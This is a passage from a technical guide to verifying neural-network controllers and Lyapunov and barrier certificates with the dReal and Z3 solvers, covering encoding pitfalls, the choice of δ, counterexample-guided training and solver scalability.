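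Partial substitution is often a good compromise. Removing only y from the example gives h = tanh(3x) and 4h ≥ 3.625, with a total slack of 5δ. Scaling an equation can also reduce the slack. If the first equation becomes 1000h = 1000 tanh(3x), h can differ from tanh(3x) by at most δ/1000, and the slack in the original layered query falls from 6δ to just over 2δ. The solver must then use smaller boxes to meet the tighter equation.

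### ReLU, max and softmax

dReal's theory allows max, min and absolute value, so a ReLU can be written as y = max(0, a). This is slightly tighter than the "either/or" form. When a is negative, the weakened equation y = max(0, a) allows y to be as low as −δ. The weakened "either/or" form allows a to be −δ in the active case and y to be another δ below a, so y can reach −2δ. The same functions express other piecewise linear activations. *Incorrect by Construction* (2020), for example, writes HardTanh as max(min(u, 1), −1). Where bounds already show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the formula can use a or 0 instead.

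A controller can use ReLU without complicating a derivative condition, because V̇ depends on the controller's output and not its derivative. Chang and colleagues use tanh in the certificate to avoid ReLU's missing gradient at the kinks. ReLU barrier certificates need a different condition at those points, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives one that is necessary and sufficient.

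For scores z₁, …, zₙ, softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

If the safety condition concerns only which class wins, the formula does not need softmax. The denominator is the same for every class and exp is increasing, so pᵢ > pⱼ exactly when zᵢ > zⱼ. The query for a counterexample to "class 1 wins" is then "z₂ ≥ z₁ or … or zₙ ≥ z₁", which splits into n − 1 simple queries.

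If the condition sets a threshold for the probability, dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(zᵢ) avoids a repeated variable. For two classes with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ = 0, interval arithmetic on exp(z₁)/(exp(z₁) + 1) gives [0.269, 1.359], which includes impossible probabilities above 1. The equivalent form 1/(1 + exp(−z₁)) gives the true range, [0.5, 0.731]. With more classes, the condition pᵢ ≥ 0.9 holds exactly when the sum of exp(zₖ − zᵢ) over all other classes k is at most 1/9.

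### Division near zero

Gao and colleagues require every function in the query to be defined on the whole closed region, which excludes 1/x for x between −1 and 1. The robot model that Peruffo and colleagues use divides by 0.5 + x² + y², which is allowed because this denominator is always at least 0.5.

Multiplying out a fraction is not always safe. Replacing y = p/q with y · q = p changes the meaning where q = 0. If p is nonzero there, no y satisfies the equation, and the query excludes without warning a state at which the real controller might divide by zero. If p is also zero, every y satisfies it, which can create a spurious counterexample. A separate query should first establish that |q| ≤ 0.01, say, has no solution in the region. Multiplying an inequality by a negative q also reverses its direction.

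In a trained network, batch normalisation usually divides by stored constants rather than a variable quantity, so the formula can merge it with the neighbouring weights.

### Weights, constants and units

A weight stored as a floating-point number is an exact rational number, with a power of two as its denominator. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is

13,421,773 / 134,217,728 ≈ 0.1000000015.

Exporting this fraction preserves the network exactly, whereas printing "0.1" describes a slightly different one. This matters for a controller because the proof applies only to the exported weights, so a rounded controller has to be deployed with the same rounded weights. A certificate is used only in the proof, so any function that satisfies the conditions will do. Edwards and colleagues therefore round the certificate's coefficients before they call the solver, which makes the query easier and leaves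 the proof valid for the rounded certificate.

Untidy coefficients can greatly increase solving time. Peruffo and colleagues took barrier candidates from SOSTOOLS, a numerical optimisation toolbox, and passed them to Z3 with a limit of 60 seconds. Of five polynomial candidates, Z3 proved one, refuted one and ran out of time on three. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to coefficients of very different sizes with many decimal digits.

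Constants in the physical model need the same care. dReal's sample input rounds π to 3.14159265. A formula can cover the true value by replacing π with a variable p, where 3.14159265 ≤ p ≤ 3.14159266. An unsat answer then holds for every p in that range, including π. Tuncali and colleagues also warn that MATLAB and dReal may interpret exp and the stored weights slightly differently. They assume that the deployed controller matches dReal's version, an assumption that needs a separate check.

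Units determine what a given δ means. In a constraint on a distance in feet, δ = 0.001 is about 0.3 millimetres. If the formula normalises distances by dividing them by 60,000, the same δ corresponds to 60 feet. Certificates have no natural unit, since 100V is a Lyapunov function whenever V is.

### Mistakes that produce a false proof

Barrier conditions are easy to get wrong because papers use different sign conventions. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) puts the safe states where B ≥ 0 and requires Ḃ ≥ 0 on the boundary, the opposite of Edwards and colleagues. Mixing the two conventions can "prove" an unsafe system safe. Let ẋ = 1, with initial states −2 ≤ x ≤ −1, unsafe states 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and B(x) = x. B is negative on the initial states, positive on the unsafe states, and Ḃ = 1. If a user combined these signs with the condition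 Ḃ ≥ 0, the solver would return unsat for all three checks, although every trajectory reaches the unsafe set.

Whether the inequality is strict can matter just as much. Peruffo and colleagues require only Ḃ ≤ 0 where B = 0, while Edwards and colleagues require Ḃ < 0. For the same system, B(x) = x³ meets the weaker condition because its derivative, 3x², is zero at x = 0. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) credits Stefan Ratschan with pointing out the need for strict inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains that the non-strict condition works if the gradient is nonzero at every boundary point, which x³ does not satisfy.

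The table lists these and other mistakes, with a test for each.

| Mistake | How it can hide a violation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input region | Reversed bounds such as 2 ≤ x ≤ 1 make every query unsat | Delete the violation constraint; the answer must become delta-sat |
| Missing negation | If every input violates the condition, the query is unsat | Use a condition that is false everywhere; the answer must be delta-sat |
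| "And" instead of "or" after negation | For ẋ = x and V = x², no nonzero state has both V ≤ 0 and V̇ ≥ 0 | Try a certificate that breaks only one condition |
| V(0) = 0 left out | For ẋ = x, V = 2 − x² passes both queries | Evaluate V(0) and f(0) exactly; both must be zero |
| Mixed barrier signs | For ẋ = 1, B = x passes | Run that example through the encoder |
| Non-strict boundary condition | For ẋ = 1, B = x³ passes | Run that example, or require a nonzero gradient |
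| Neuron bounds too narrow | The formula excludes some real runs of the network | Derive the bounds by interval arithmetic, then check them on random inputs |
| Transposed weights or missing normalisation | The formula describes a different network | Fix the inputs and compare the formula's output with the network's |
| Wrong derivative | The solver checks the wrong V̇ | Compare V̇ with (V(x + τf(x)) − V(x))/τ for a small τ |
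| Gaps between cells | No query covers a violation in the gap | Build neighbouring cells from one shared list of edges |

When a test expects delta-sat, the returned point should be checked against the original constraints. A solver can return delta-sat at δ = 0.001 even for an empty region such as 1.0005 ≤ x ≤ 1, written as two ordinary constraints, because the weakened constraints have a solution. Substituting a known valid input into the formula avoids this problem.

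## Choosing δ and acting on a delta-sat answer

Since unsat is exact at every δ, the choice of δ only affects how often a true condition returns delta-sat. If the condition holds with a positive margin, any δ below that margin prevents a delta-sat answer. A numerical optimiser can estimate the margin by searching the region for the point where the condition comes closest to failing. Because the optimiser may miss that point, its result is only an upper bound on the margin. δ should therefore be well below the result, perhaps a tenth of it.

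In branch-and-prune, δ determines how small a box must become before the solver may stop and return delta-sat. If the solver returns unsat at δ = 0.01, it has discarded every box before it became that small, so the basic algorithm would make the same splits at δ = 0.0001. A smaller δ therefore adds work on queries that have solutions or nearly have them, and a large δ is useful mainly for finding candidate violations quickly.

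### Why a Lyapunov query leaves out a ball

A Lyapunov condition has no margin at the equilibrium. V(0) = 0 by definition, and V̇(0) = ∇V(0) · f(0) = 0 because f(0) = 0. Both functions are continuous, so they stay close to zero near the equilibrium. Training cannot change this, because it is true of every Lyapunov function.

The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium from the query by adding the constraint x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε, as in the encoding of Chang and colleagues. Here ε is the squared radius, so ε = 0.01 excludes a ball of radius 0.1.

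How small δ must then be is easiest to see for the system ẋ = −x with V = x² and V̇ = −2x². The query is

x² ≥ ε and (x² ≤ 0 or −2x² ≥ 0),

and its δ-weakening is

x² ≥ ε − δ and (x² ≤ δ or −2x² ≥ −δ).

- **Derivative part:** x² must be at least ε − δ and at most δ/2. No x satisfies both if δ/2 < ε − δ, which means δ < 2ε/3.
- **Positivity part:** x² must be at least ε − δ and at most δ. No x satisfies both if δ < ε − δ, which means δ < ε/2.

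A delta-complete solver must therefore return unsat for the whole query if δ < ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.005. At δ = 0.006, the solver must still return unsat for the derivative query alone, but it may return delta-sat for the positivity query.

The weakening also relaxes the constraint that excludes the ball around the equilibrium. If δ is at least ε, the relaxed constraint admits the equilibrium, where V and V̇ are both zero. The solver may then return delta-sat for any certificate, even a valid one.

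The same calculation works for other certificates. Suppose V ≥ a|x|² and V̇ ≤ −b|x|² throughout the region, and let m be the smaller of a and b. The solver must return unsat if

δ < εm/(1 + m).

For V = x², m is 1 and the limit is ε/2. A flat certificate with m = 0.01 needs δ < ε/101, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.01. A steep one with m = 100 allows δ up to 0.99ε, but the limit never exceeds ε for any certificate. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend a δ much smaller than ε to reduce spurious counterexamples.

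### What remains unproved inside the ball

An unsat answer now shows that V falls along trajectories everywhere in the region outside the ball. Let M be the largest value of V on the ball, and take a trajectory that starts in a set {V ≤ β} inside the region, with β above M. The trajectory cannot leave that set, and it must reach the ball in finite time because V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate outside the ball. The trajectory may leave the ball again, but V will stay at or below M.

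The trajectory need not converge to the equilibrium, though. For the system ẋ = x − 400x³ and V = x²,

V̇ = 2x²(1 − 400x²),

which is at most −0.06 when |x| is between 0.1 and 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a delta-complete solver must return unsat. Yet the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts anywhere else moves towards 0.05 or −0.05. Abate and colleagues use the term practical stability, or Lagrange stability, for the weaker guarantee that remains when a proof leaves out a neighbourhood. Their own exact queries leave out only the equilibrium itself.

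A local linear analysis can cover the ball. Near the equilibrium, f(x) is close to Ax, where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at 0. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. This test alone doesn't determine how far the stable neighbourhood extends, so one must also bound the error of the linear approximation. For the damped pendulum ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − x₂, the steps are:

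1. Replace sin x₁ by x₁ and find a quadratic function that decreases along the linear system. W = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² works, because its derivative there is exactly −|x|².
2. Bound the error. The difference between sin x₁ and x₁ is at most |x₁|³/6, which adds at most 0.373|x|⁴ to Ẇ. For the real pendulum, Ẇ ≤ −|x|²(1 − 0.373|x|²), which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1.63.
3. Check that the ball fits. The ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the set W ≤ 0.0181, and that set lies within 0.162 of the origin, far inside the limit of 1.63.

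The SMT proof shows that trajectories reach the ball, and the linear analysis shows that any trajectory that enters it converges to the equilibrium.

The linear analysis has to use the final controller. Chang and colleagues start training from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller computed from the linearised system. Training changes its coefficients, so the LQR's stability guarantee no longer applies.

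If the linear analysis is inconclusive, which happens when an eigenvalue has real part zero, one may still be able to prove the weaker claim that a trajectory starting in a smaller inner ball never leaves the original ball. It is enough to show that V is lower everywhere in the inner ball than anywhere outside the original ball, and that V̇ is negative outside the inner ball. To leave the original ball, a trajectory would then need V to increase between the two balls, where V decreases. For V = x² with radii 0.05 and 0.1, V is at most 0.0025 in the inner ball and at least 0.01 outside the original ball. These inequalities have positive margins, so a delta-complete solver can prove them.

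### Evaluating the returned point

The first step after a delta-sat answer is to evaluate the original constraints at a point in the returned box, such as its midpoint. If the formula has a variable for each neuron, the evaluation should take only the network's inputs from that point and recompute the neurons from them, because the returned neuron values may be off by the tolerance. It should also use interval arithmetic with outward rounding, so that the sign of the result is certain.

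| Result at the point | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All constraints of the original query hold | The violation is real | Retrain, or claim less |
| The point lies inside the excluded ball | The relaxed ball constraint let it in | Lower δ further below ε |
| The safety condition holds there, but only by a small amount v | The margin is at most v | Lower δ below v, or increase the margin |
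| The computed interval contains zero | The precision is too low | Repeat with more digits |
| An equation in the query holds only approximately | A solution may lie nearby | Try to certify one |

For V = x² with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.008, the solver might return x = 0.06. This point is inside the ball because x² = 0.0036 is below 0.01. V is positive there and V̇ is −0.0072, so nothing is wrong with the certificate. At δ = 0.004, the solver must return unsat.

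If the point is not a violation, a few steps of numerical optimisation from there are still worth running, since a real violation may be close by and the steps take far less time than another solver run.

When a query directly concerns the network's output, a real violation means the network breaks its safety condition. A real violation in a query about a Lyapunov or barrier function refutes only that candidate function. The system may still be stable or safe, and a different certificate may prove it.

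One way to increase the margin is to raise ε, which excludes more of the states where V̇ is close to zero but leaves a larger ball unproved. Shrinking the region can also help if the problem is near its edge. Retraining can produce a certificate that satisfies its conditions by a wider margin.

### When a smaller δ never settles the question

If the margin is zero, retrying with a smaller δ, as Gao and colleagues suggest, may never end. For example, the condition x² ≥ 0 is true on [−1, 1], so the query x² < 0 has no solution, but x = 0 satisfies the weakened query at every δ. The condition x² > 0 is false at x = 0. A solver may return delta-sat at every δ for both conditions, so a long series of delta-sat answers does not show whether a condition is true.

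One can often recognise such a case by running the solver at δ = 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and evaluating the condition at each returned point. If the values shrink with δ and the points gather in one place, the margin there is probably zero, and reformulating the query will help more than another run. If the points gather at the equilibrium, the query needs a ball constraint. If they gather where the initial set touches the surface B = 0, a slightly different barrier may solve the problem.

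Lowering δ also did little to help dReal in the solver comparison by Gallego-Hernández and colleagues, so it is worth looking at the returned point before spending hours on another run with a smaller δ.

### Certifying a true solution

If the query contains only inequalities, one point that satisfies them all proves that the query is satisfiable. Equations are harder because their solutions are usually irrational, so no floating-point number satisfies them exactly. The boundary query for a barrier function, "B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0", has this problem.

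With one unknown, a change of sign is enough. Take the earlier system ẋ₁ = −x₂², ẋ₂ = sin x₁ and the flawed barrier candidate

B(x) = tanh(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1) − 0.1.

Suppose the solver returns delta-sat with a point near x₁ = 1.1, x₂ = 0. With x₂ fixed at 0, B is about −0.0003 at x₁ = 1.10 and about +0.0096 at x₁ = 1.11. B is continuous, so it is exactly zero somewhere between these points. Interval arithmetic shows that Ḃ is at least 0.44 on the whole interval. The boundary query therefore has a true solution, although this argument does not give its exact coordinates.

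The topological degree test extends this idea to n equations in n unknowns. The degree is an integer that a program can compute for a continuous function on a box, provided the function has no zero on the box's boundary. If the degree is not zero, the equations have a solution inside the box. With one unknown on an interval [a, b], the degree is (sign f(b) − sign f(a))/2, where each sign is 1 or −1. For example, f(x) = x has degree (1 − (−1))/2 = 1 on [−1, 1].

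A degree of zero does not show whether a root exists. The function x² also has a root in [−1, 1], but its degree is 0 because it is positive at both ends. Lipparini and Ratschan (2023), in *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem*, connect this failure to robustness. The equation x² = 0 loses its solution if any positive number, however small, is added to x². The test succeeds for x³ = 0, which keeps a solution under every small change. They report that, for a natural definition of robustness, the test can prove satisfiability in all robust cases.

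The test works in practice only on small boxes, so a solver needs a good guess first. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, in *Handling Polynomial and Transcendental Functions in SMT via Unconstrained Optimisation*, built a tool called ugotNL that finds one numerically:

1. It turns the formula into a cost function that is never negative. An equation f = 0 contributes f², and an inequality f ≤ 0 contributes f² where it fails and nothing where it holds. "And" becomes a sum and "or" becomes a product. Every solution of the formula has cost zero.
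2. It searches for low-cost points by alternating local minimisation with random jumps.
3. It puts a small box around each promising point.
4. It computes the degree for the equations and uses interval arithmetic to check that the inequalities hold throughout the box. If the box is too large for this, it splits the box and tries again.

If both checks succeed, the answer is an exact sat. On queries that aren't robust, the procedure may run forever.

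The number of equations must equal the number of unknowns. If there are more unknowns, the user can fix some of them at numerical values, as with x₂ = 0 in the barrier example. Lipparini and Ratschan turn these choices into a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate records which alternative of each "or" should hold, which variables have fixed values and which boxes contain the rest. In one of their examples, z is fixed at 0.2, x lies in [−0.1, 0.05] and y lies in [1.4, 1.9]. The checker computes only the degree and a few interval bounds, without repeating the search.

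Substituting a neural network's neuron equations into each other first leaves a Lyapunov query with no equations, so evaluating one point is enough. The degree test is worth the effort mainly for barrier boundaries and for models with equations that substitution cannot remove.

### Training with counterexamples

A delta-sat answer is most useful while the certificate is still in training, in a loop of learner and solver like the one that Abate and colleagues run with Z3. In the version by Chang and colleagues, the learner trains the controller and the certificate together:

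1. Choose random states from the region. Set the controller to the LQR solution and give the certificate random weights.
2. Train both by gradient descent to reduce the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over the chosen states, plus V(0)².
3. Write the Lyapunov query for the trained functions, with fixed values of ε and δ, and pass it to dReal.
4. If dReal returns unsat, stop. The certificate satisfies the conditions everywhere in the region outside the ball.
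5. If dReal returns delta-sat, add the returned point to the training states and go back to step 2.

A state with V = 0.3 and V̇ = 0.2 adds 0.2 to the sum in step 2 because V should be decreasing there, while a state with V = 0.3 and V̇ = −0.5 adds nothing. When the training loss is zero, the conditions hold at the chosen states, except that V or V̇ may be exactly zero where the condition requires a strict inequality. The conditions may still be violated between those states, so a proof requires step 4.

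Adding one point at a time can be slow. Abate and colleagues found that the learner may overfit to each new point, which leads to a long series of counterexamples close together, so they also add random points near each counterexample. They do not guarantee that the loop ends, since the network may be too small to represent any valid certificate, or the system may have none.

### Why spurious counterexamples do no harm to the proof

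Some of the points that dReal returns in step 5 will be spurious. The final proof does not depend on them, because it rests only on the unsat answer for the last certificate. That answer is exact even if the learner trained on wrong or irrelevant points. Chang and colleagues also note that the returned points carry no labels. The learner computes V and V̇ at each point itself, so it never treats a good state as a bad one.

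Spurious points can still stall the training. Suppose dReal returns a point where V = 0.3 and V̇ = −0.004, with δ = 0.01. The condition holds there, so the point adds nothing to the loss. If the other states add nothing either and V(0) is zero, the network does not change, so the next query is the same as the last and dReal may return the same point again.

Adding an offset τ larger than δ to the loss solves this. The term max(0, V̇) becomes max(0, V̇ + τ), and max(0, −V) becomes max(0, τ − V). Every point that satisfies the weakened query has V ≤ δ or V̇ ≥ −δ, so it adds at least τ − δ to the sum. With τ = 0.02, the point in the example adds 0.016, and the learner pushes V̇ further below zero. Abate and colleagues use an offset of this kind to make training more numerically stable. The learner should leave out states deep inside the excluded ball, because no certificate can meet the offset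 at the equilibrium. For the same reason, τ must be small enough for a certificate to meet it at the edge of the ball.

Early in training, a fairly large δ is reasonable because a rough counterexample is as useful to the learner as a precise one. Once the real violations have disappeared, a smaller δ avoids wasting training rounds on spurious counterexamples.

### Neural Lyapunov control on four systems

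Chang and colleagues tested the loop in 2019, calling it neural Lyapunov control, and later tools reuse it. Earlier work had either combined a learner with a solver for polynomial certificates or trained neural certificates and checked them only at sampled states. Chang and colleagues used tanh networks as certificates and checked the conditions over whole regions with dReal.

The four systems were an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle following a circular path, a ducted fan that models a landing aircraft, and a two-link balancing robot. During training, ε was 0.25 and δ was 0.01. Chang and colleagues then rechecked the results with the smaller ε shown here.

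| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time | Training iterations | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 | 0.01 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 1,455.16 | 50.84 | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 6,000 | 458.27 | 4,000 | 0.01 |

The paper gives no unit for the times, but seconds seem most likely, which would put the longest solver time at just under eight minutes. The conference version has the same numbers, but Chang and colleagues call the last system "humanoid balancing" there. Learning took at least 13 times as long as solving on every system. The number of state variables does not explain the solver times by itself, since the solver took nine times as long on the robot, which has four state variables, as on the fan, which has six.

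On the pendulum, the conditions held for all states up to a distance of 6 from the equilibrium, apart from the excluded ball. A polynomial certificate from sum-of-squares optimisation, an established numerical method, covered only an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Of the four systems, only the pendulum had such a polynomial pass the solver's check. Chang and colleagues report that their regions of attraction (the sets of starting states from which the system settles at the equilibrium) were 300 to 600 percent larger than those from LQR.

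They also write that the choice of ε and δ does not affect the stability guarantee. This is correct for δ, but ε determines which states the proof covers. Under the paper's formula, the pendulum's final ε of 0.04 leaves out a ball of radius 0.2. If the angle is in radians, that is a tilt of about 11 degrees, which is hard to call "physically insignificant," as the paper does. In the pseudocode, however, ε itself is the radius, which would make the tilt about 2 degrees.

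This ambiguity matters for the balancing robot, whose verified region has a radius of 0.5. If ε = 0.25 is a squared radius, the excluded ball also has a radius of 0.5, and the query used in training covered only the edge of the region. So either the experiments used ε as a radius, or only the final check was meaningful for this robot.

The paper gives no separate value of δ for the final checks. With ε = 0.01 as a squared radius, if δ were also 0.01, the weakened query would include the equilibrium, and a delta-complete solver could return delta-sat for every certificate. An unsat answer from dReal would still be exact, but anyone repeating the experiment should use a smaller δ.

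### The relaxed conditions

For the ducted fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues "numerically relaxed the conditions slightly" after training converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. This relaxation affects their claim more than any choice of δ. The paper refers readers to its website for details.

The δ-weakening makes the query easier to satisfy, so it can only make an unsat answer harder to obtain. Relaxing the Lyapunov conditions has the opposite effect. If the derivative condition changes from V̇ < 0 to V̇ < 0.01, the solver searches only for states with V̇ ≥ 0.01, so it can return unsat even if V increases in some places.

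For example, the system ẋ = 0.001x is unstable, because every trajectory that starts away from the origin moves further away. With V = x² on |x| ≤ 1, V̇ = 0.002x² is at most 0.002, so the relaxed query "V̇ ≥ 0.01" is unsat. The positivity query outside the ball is also unsat. Both answers are exact even though the system is unstable.

The unsat answers for the fan and the robot prove only the relaxed conditions, which do not by themselves imply stability. Both systems may still be stable, since the relaxation was small and V̇ may well have been negative everywhere outside the ball. The paper reports proofs of the original conditions only for the pendulum and the vehicle, which have two state variables each. The comparison with LQR on the fan and the robot also relies on the relaxed conditions.

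A second query can often repair a relaxed proof. If the solver proves the original condition V̇ < 0 outside a larger ball, trajectories from a suitable set {V ≤ β} still reach that ball, and the relaxation matters only inside it. A local linear analysis may then cover the region inside the ball. If the numerical trouble persists with the larger ball, the remaining options are to retrain with a larger offset or to try another solver on the original condition.

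## How large a network the solver can verify

Published proofs with dReal mostly cover networks with one or two hidden layers, up to about 60 neurons, and two or three state variables. Some papers report larger networks, but either the query was easy for another reason or the solver left part of the region undecided.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami report the most systematic measurements in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). They timed dReal on Lyapunov networks for six controlled systems, from a pendulum to a robot arm, training each network with four random seeds and running every query on the same desktop computer.

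Two of the older results come from general tools. *LyZNet* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) trains a Lyapunov network and uses dReal to prove that trajectories from a large region settle at the equilibrium. Fossil trains Lyapunov functions, barriers and other certificates and passes them to Z3 or dReal. Its second version, *Fossil 2.0* (2023), can train a controller at the same time.

In the table, "unsolved" means that the solver gave no answer within the limit. Plus signs separate hidden layers.

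| Study | Property | States or inputs | Network | Solver | Time | Limit and machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Lyapunov, V > 0 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 hidden layers, smooth | dReal | 0.06 s, 55 s, unsolved | 1 h; desktop, 64 GB |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Lyapunov, V̇ < 0 | 2 | 1 hidden layer, smooth | dReal | about 989 s, 2 of 4 unsolved | 1 h; same |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Lyapunov, V > 0 | 4 | 1 hidden layer, smooth | dReal | unsolved | 1 h; same |
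| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Lyapunov, V̇ < 0 | 8 | 1 hidden layer, smooth | dReal | unsolved | 12 h; same |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Region of attraction | 2 | 30 + 30 | dReal | 200–2,000 s | 2020 laptop |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2023 | Barrier | 2 | 10 + 10, sigmoid | dReal | mean 14 s with training | all 10 runs solved |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2023 | Barrier | 8 | 10, linear | Z3 or dReal | mean 52 s with training | 3 of 10 runs failed |
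| Peruffo and colleagues, 2020 | Barrier | 2 | 10, polynomial | dReal, δ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 s | 60 s; laptop, 8 GB |
| Peruffo and colleagues, 2020 | Barrier | 8 | 2, linear | Z3 | 75 s over two rounds | 60 s; same |
| Abate and colleagues, 2020 | Lyapunov, radius 500 | 2 | 200, square | Z3 | 372 s with training | 30 s for verification |
| Abate and colleagues, 2020 | Lyapunov, radius 50 | 2 | 100 + 50, square | Z3 | 158 s with training | 30 s; unsolved from radius 100 |
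| Serrano and colleagues, 2020 | Distance error below 0.25 m | 2 | 448, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh | dReal | 208 h, 126 of 400 cells undecided | 24-core server, 1 TB |

Chang and colleagues report solver times of up to about 458 seconds, which fit the same pattern, although they relaxed the conditions for their two largest systems.

### Why neuron counts mislead

The 200-neuron network of Abate and colleagues looks large. But its neurons have no biases and square their inputs, so for two state variables x and y the whole network simplifies to

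V(x, y) = px² + qxy + ry².

A network with one input and one layer of squaring neurons simplifies to a quadratic with three coefficients, however many neurons it contains. Two such layers give a polynomial of degree 4 with five coefficients. Extra neurons add weights to train, but they do not make the simplified function more complicated.

The eight-dimensional barrier of Peruffo and colleagues has only two neurons, both with linear activations, so the barrier is a linear function of the state. The system's differential equation is also linear. The eight-state benchmark in the Fossil study uses linear activations too, so neither result shows that a solver can verify a nonlinear network in eight dimensions.

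The barrier study by Peruffo and colleagues describes one tanh barrier as a "10-layer" network, which dReal verified in 0.02 seconds. That would be surprising, since dReal could not finish with three hidden layers in the 2026 measurements. "10-layer" may be a mistake for ten neurons, because the other three networks that the paper verifies with dReal all have ten neurons per layer.

The perception study by Serrano and colleagues used a network that is large by the table's standards. The image generator has 128 ReLU neurons and produces 256 pixels through sigmoids, and the distance estimator adds 64 tanh neurons. Together they have about 8,600 weights and biases. However, the generator reduces the input to two numbers, and each of the 400 queries covered only a small cell of the input region. dReal proved 218 cells correct, 56 contained a violation, and almost a third remained undecided. The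 work took more than eight days, with up to five cells processed at once.

A second experiment added a third input, which controlled breaks in the lane marking, and the proved share fell from 55 to 37 percent. The third input may not have caused the drop, because Serrano and colleagues also changed the distance estimator, the region and the permitted error.

### What makes a query slow

The evidence is clearest for **depth**. When Wei and colleagues added a second hidden layer to the pendulum's Lyapunov network, the time to prove V > 0 rose from 0.06 to 55 seconds. With a third, dReal did not finish within an hour. In the four cases where dReal finished with both one and two hidden layers, the second layer multiplied the time by roughly 400 to 3,000. The comparison is nearly controlled because the system, solver and machine stayed the same, but each depth needed a newly trained network, so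 the margin may also have changed.

The evidence on **width** is much weaker. Abate and colleagues increased a single layer from 2 to 200 neurons on a disc of radius 10, and the total time, including training, rose from 0.06 to 11 seconds. The function stayed quadratic throughout. No study in the table varies only the width of a tanh network.

Repeated variables probably explain much of the difference in solving time between the two Lyapunov conditions. For the pendulum network with one hidden layer, checking V > 0 took 0.06 seconds. Checking the decrease condition took about 989 seconds when dReal finished, and two of the four runs exceeded an hour. The decrease condition contains the gradient of the certificate, the neural controller, the pendulum's sine and an allowance for disturbances, so the same state variables appear many more times. For a unicycle following a circular path, dReal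 ran out of memory on this condition when the certificate had two hidden layers. The two conditions use the same network but different margins, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of repetition.

**The region and the margin** can affect solving time more than the network does. Wei and colleagues used dReal to check two properties of the same one-hidden-layer network for a system with three state variables. Checking whether V is positive on a cube with sides of length 10, excluding a small ball around the equilibrium, took 33 seconds on average. Checking whether V stays below a chosen level inside a ball of radius 0.5 took 0.04 seconds. Neither query contains a derivative, but the first covers a much larger region, and its margin is small near the excluded ball, where V is close to zero.

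LyZNet provides a cleaner test of region size. Liu and colleagues used it on a ten-dimensional system with a quadratic Lyapunov function and no neural network, keeping the system and function the same while varying the region. dReal needed 0.19 seconds when each variable ranged from −1 to 1, and 4.3 seconds for −4 to 4. For −10 to 10, it had not finished after 12 hours. dReal can therefore handle ten variables if the function is simple and the region is small.

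The effect of dimension is harder to isolate. With one hidden layer, dReal proved V > 0 in at most 0.1 seconds for the two-state systems of Wei and colleagues and in 33 seconds for the three-state system, but it failed to do so within an hour for four, six and eight states. The systems also differ in their dynamics and regions, so this is not a controlled comparison. Peruffo and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence because they used the same small linear architecture for three related systems. Z3 took 0.17 seconds for four states, 1.3 seconds for six and 75 seconds for eight.

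Some queries treat the network's weights as variables as well as its inputs. Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, used dReal to bound how much a classifier's output can change when its weights change slightly. Their two larger networks each have two inputs, three hidden neurons and nine weights between layers, which makes at least 11 variables. Some of the reported bounds look wrong, because for both of these networks the reported maximum change in the output falls when the permitted change in the weights doubles. A true maximum could not fall when larger changes are allowed.

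A small δ does not necessarily slow down a proof. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶, and dReal needed at most 0.04 seconds in total for each of their four benchmarks. This is expected of branch-and-prune, but they did not repeat the queries at other values of δ, so the result does not measure its effect.

**Satisfiable queries** may be faster than proofs because the solver can stop at the first solution. Serrano and colleagues observed this in their cells, but they had already evaluated the network at the centre of each cell, which finds some violations before dReal starts. The cells also covered different parts of the region, so their observation too is only an impression.

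The random seed also has a large effect on run time. In one Fossil benchmark with three state variables, ten runs with different seeds took between 1.2 and 288 seconds. Training took at most 0.04 seconds, so almost all the variation came from verification. A single successful run is therefore poor evidence of how a solver scales.

### Making the query smaller

If the whole system is too large, its structure may allow separate proofs for smaller parts. Liu and colleagues split the ten-dimensional system into five parts with two variables each and treated the remaining terms as interactions between them. LyZNet then finished in about two seconds on the region where the undivided query had run for 12 hours. This works when the parts interact weakly enough. In this example, most variables appear in only a few equations.

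LyZNet also removes the zero margin at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, it writes the system as ẋ = Ax + g(x), where g contains the nonlinear part, and uses the quadratic function V = xᵀPx. The decrease condition follows if

2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|²

for a suitable constant r > 0. Both sides are zero at the equilibrium, so dReal would return a spurious counterexample nearby. LyZNet instead checks the stronger condition

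2‖P · Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. At the equilibrium the left side is zero but the right side is still r, so the condition has a positive margin.

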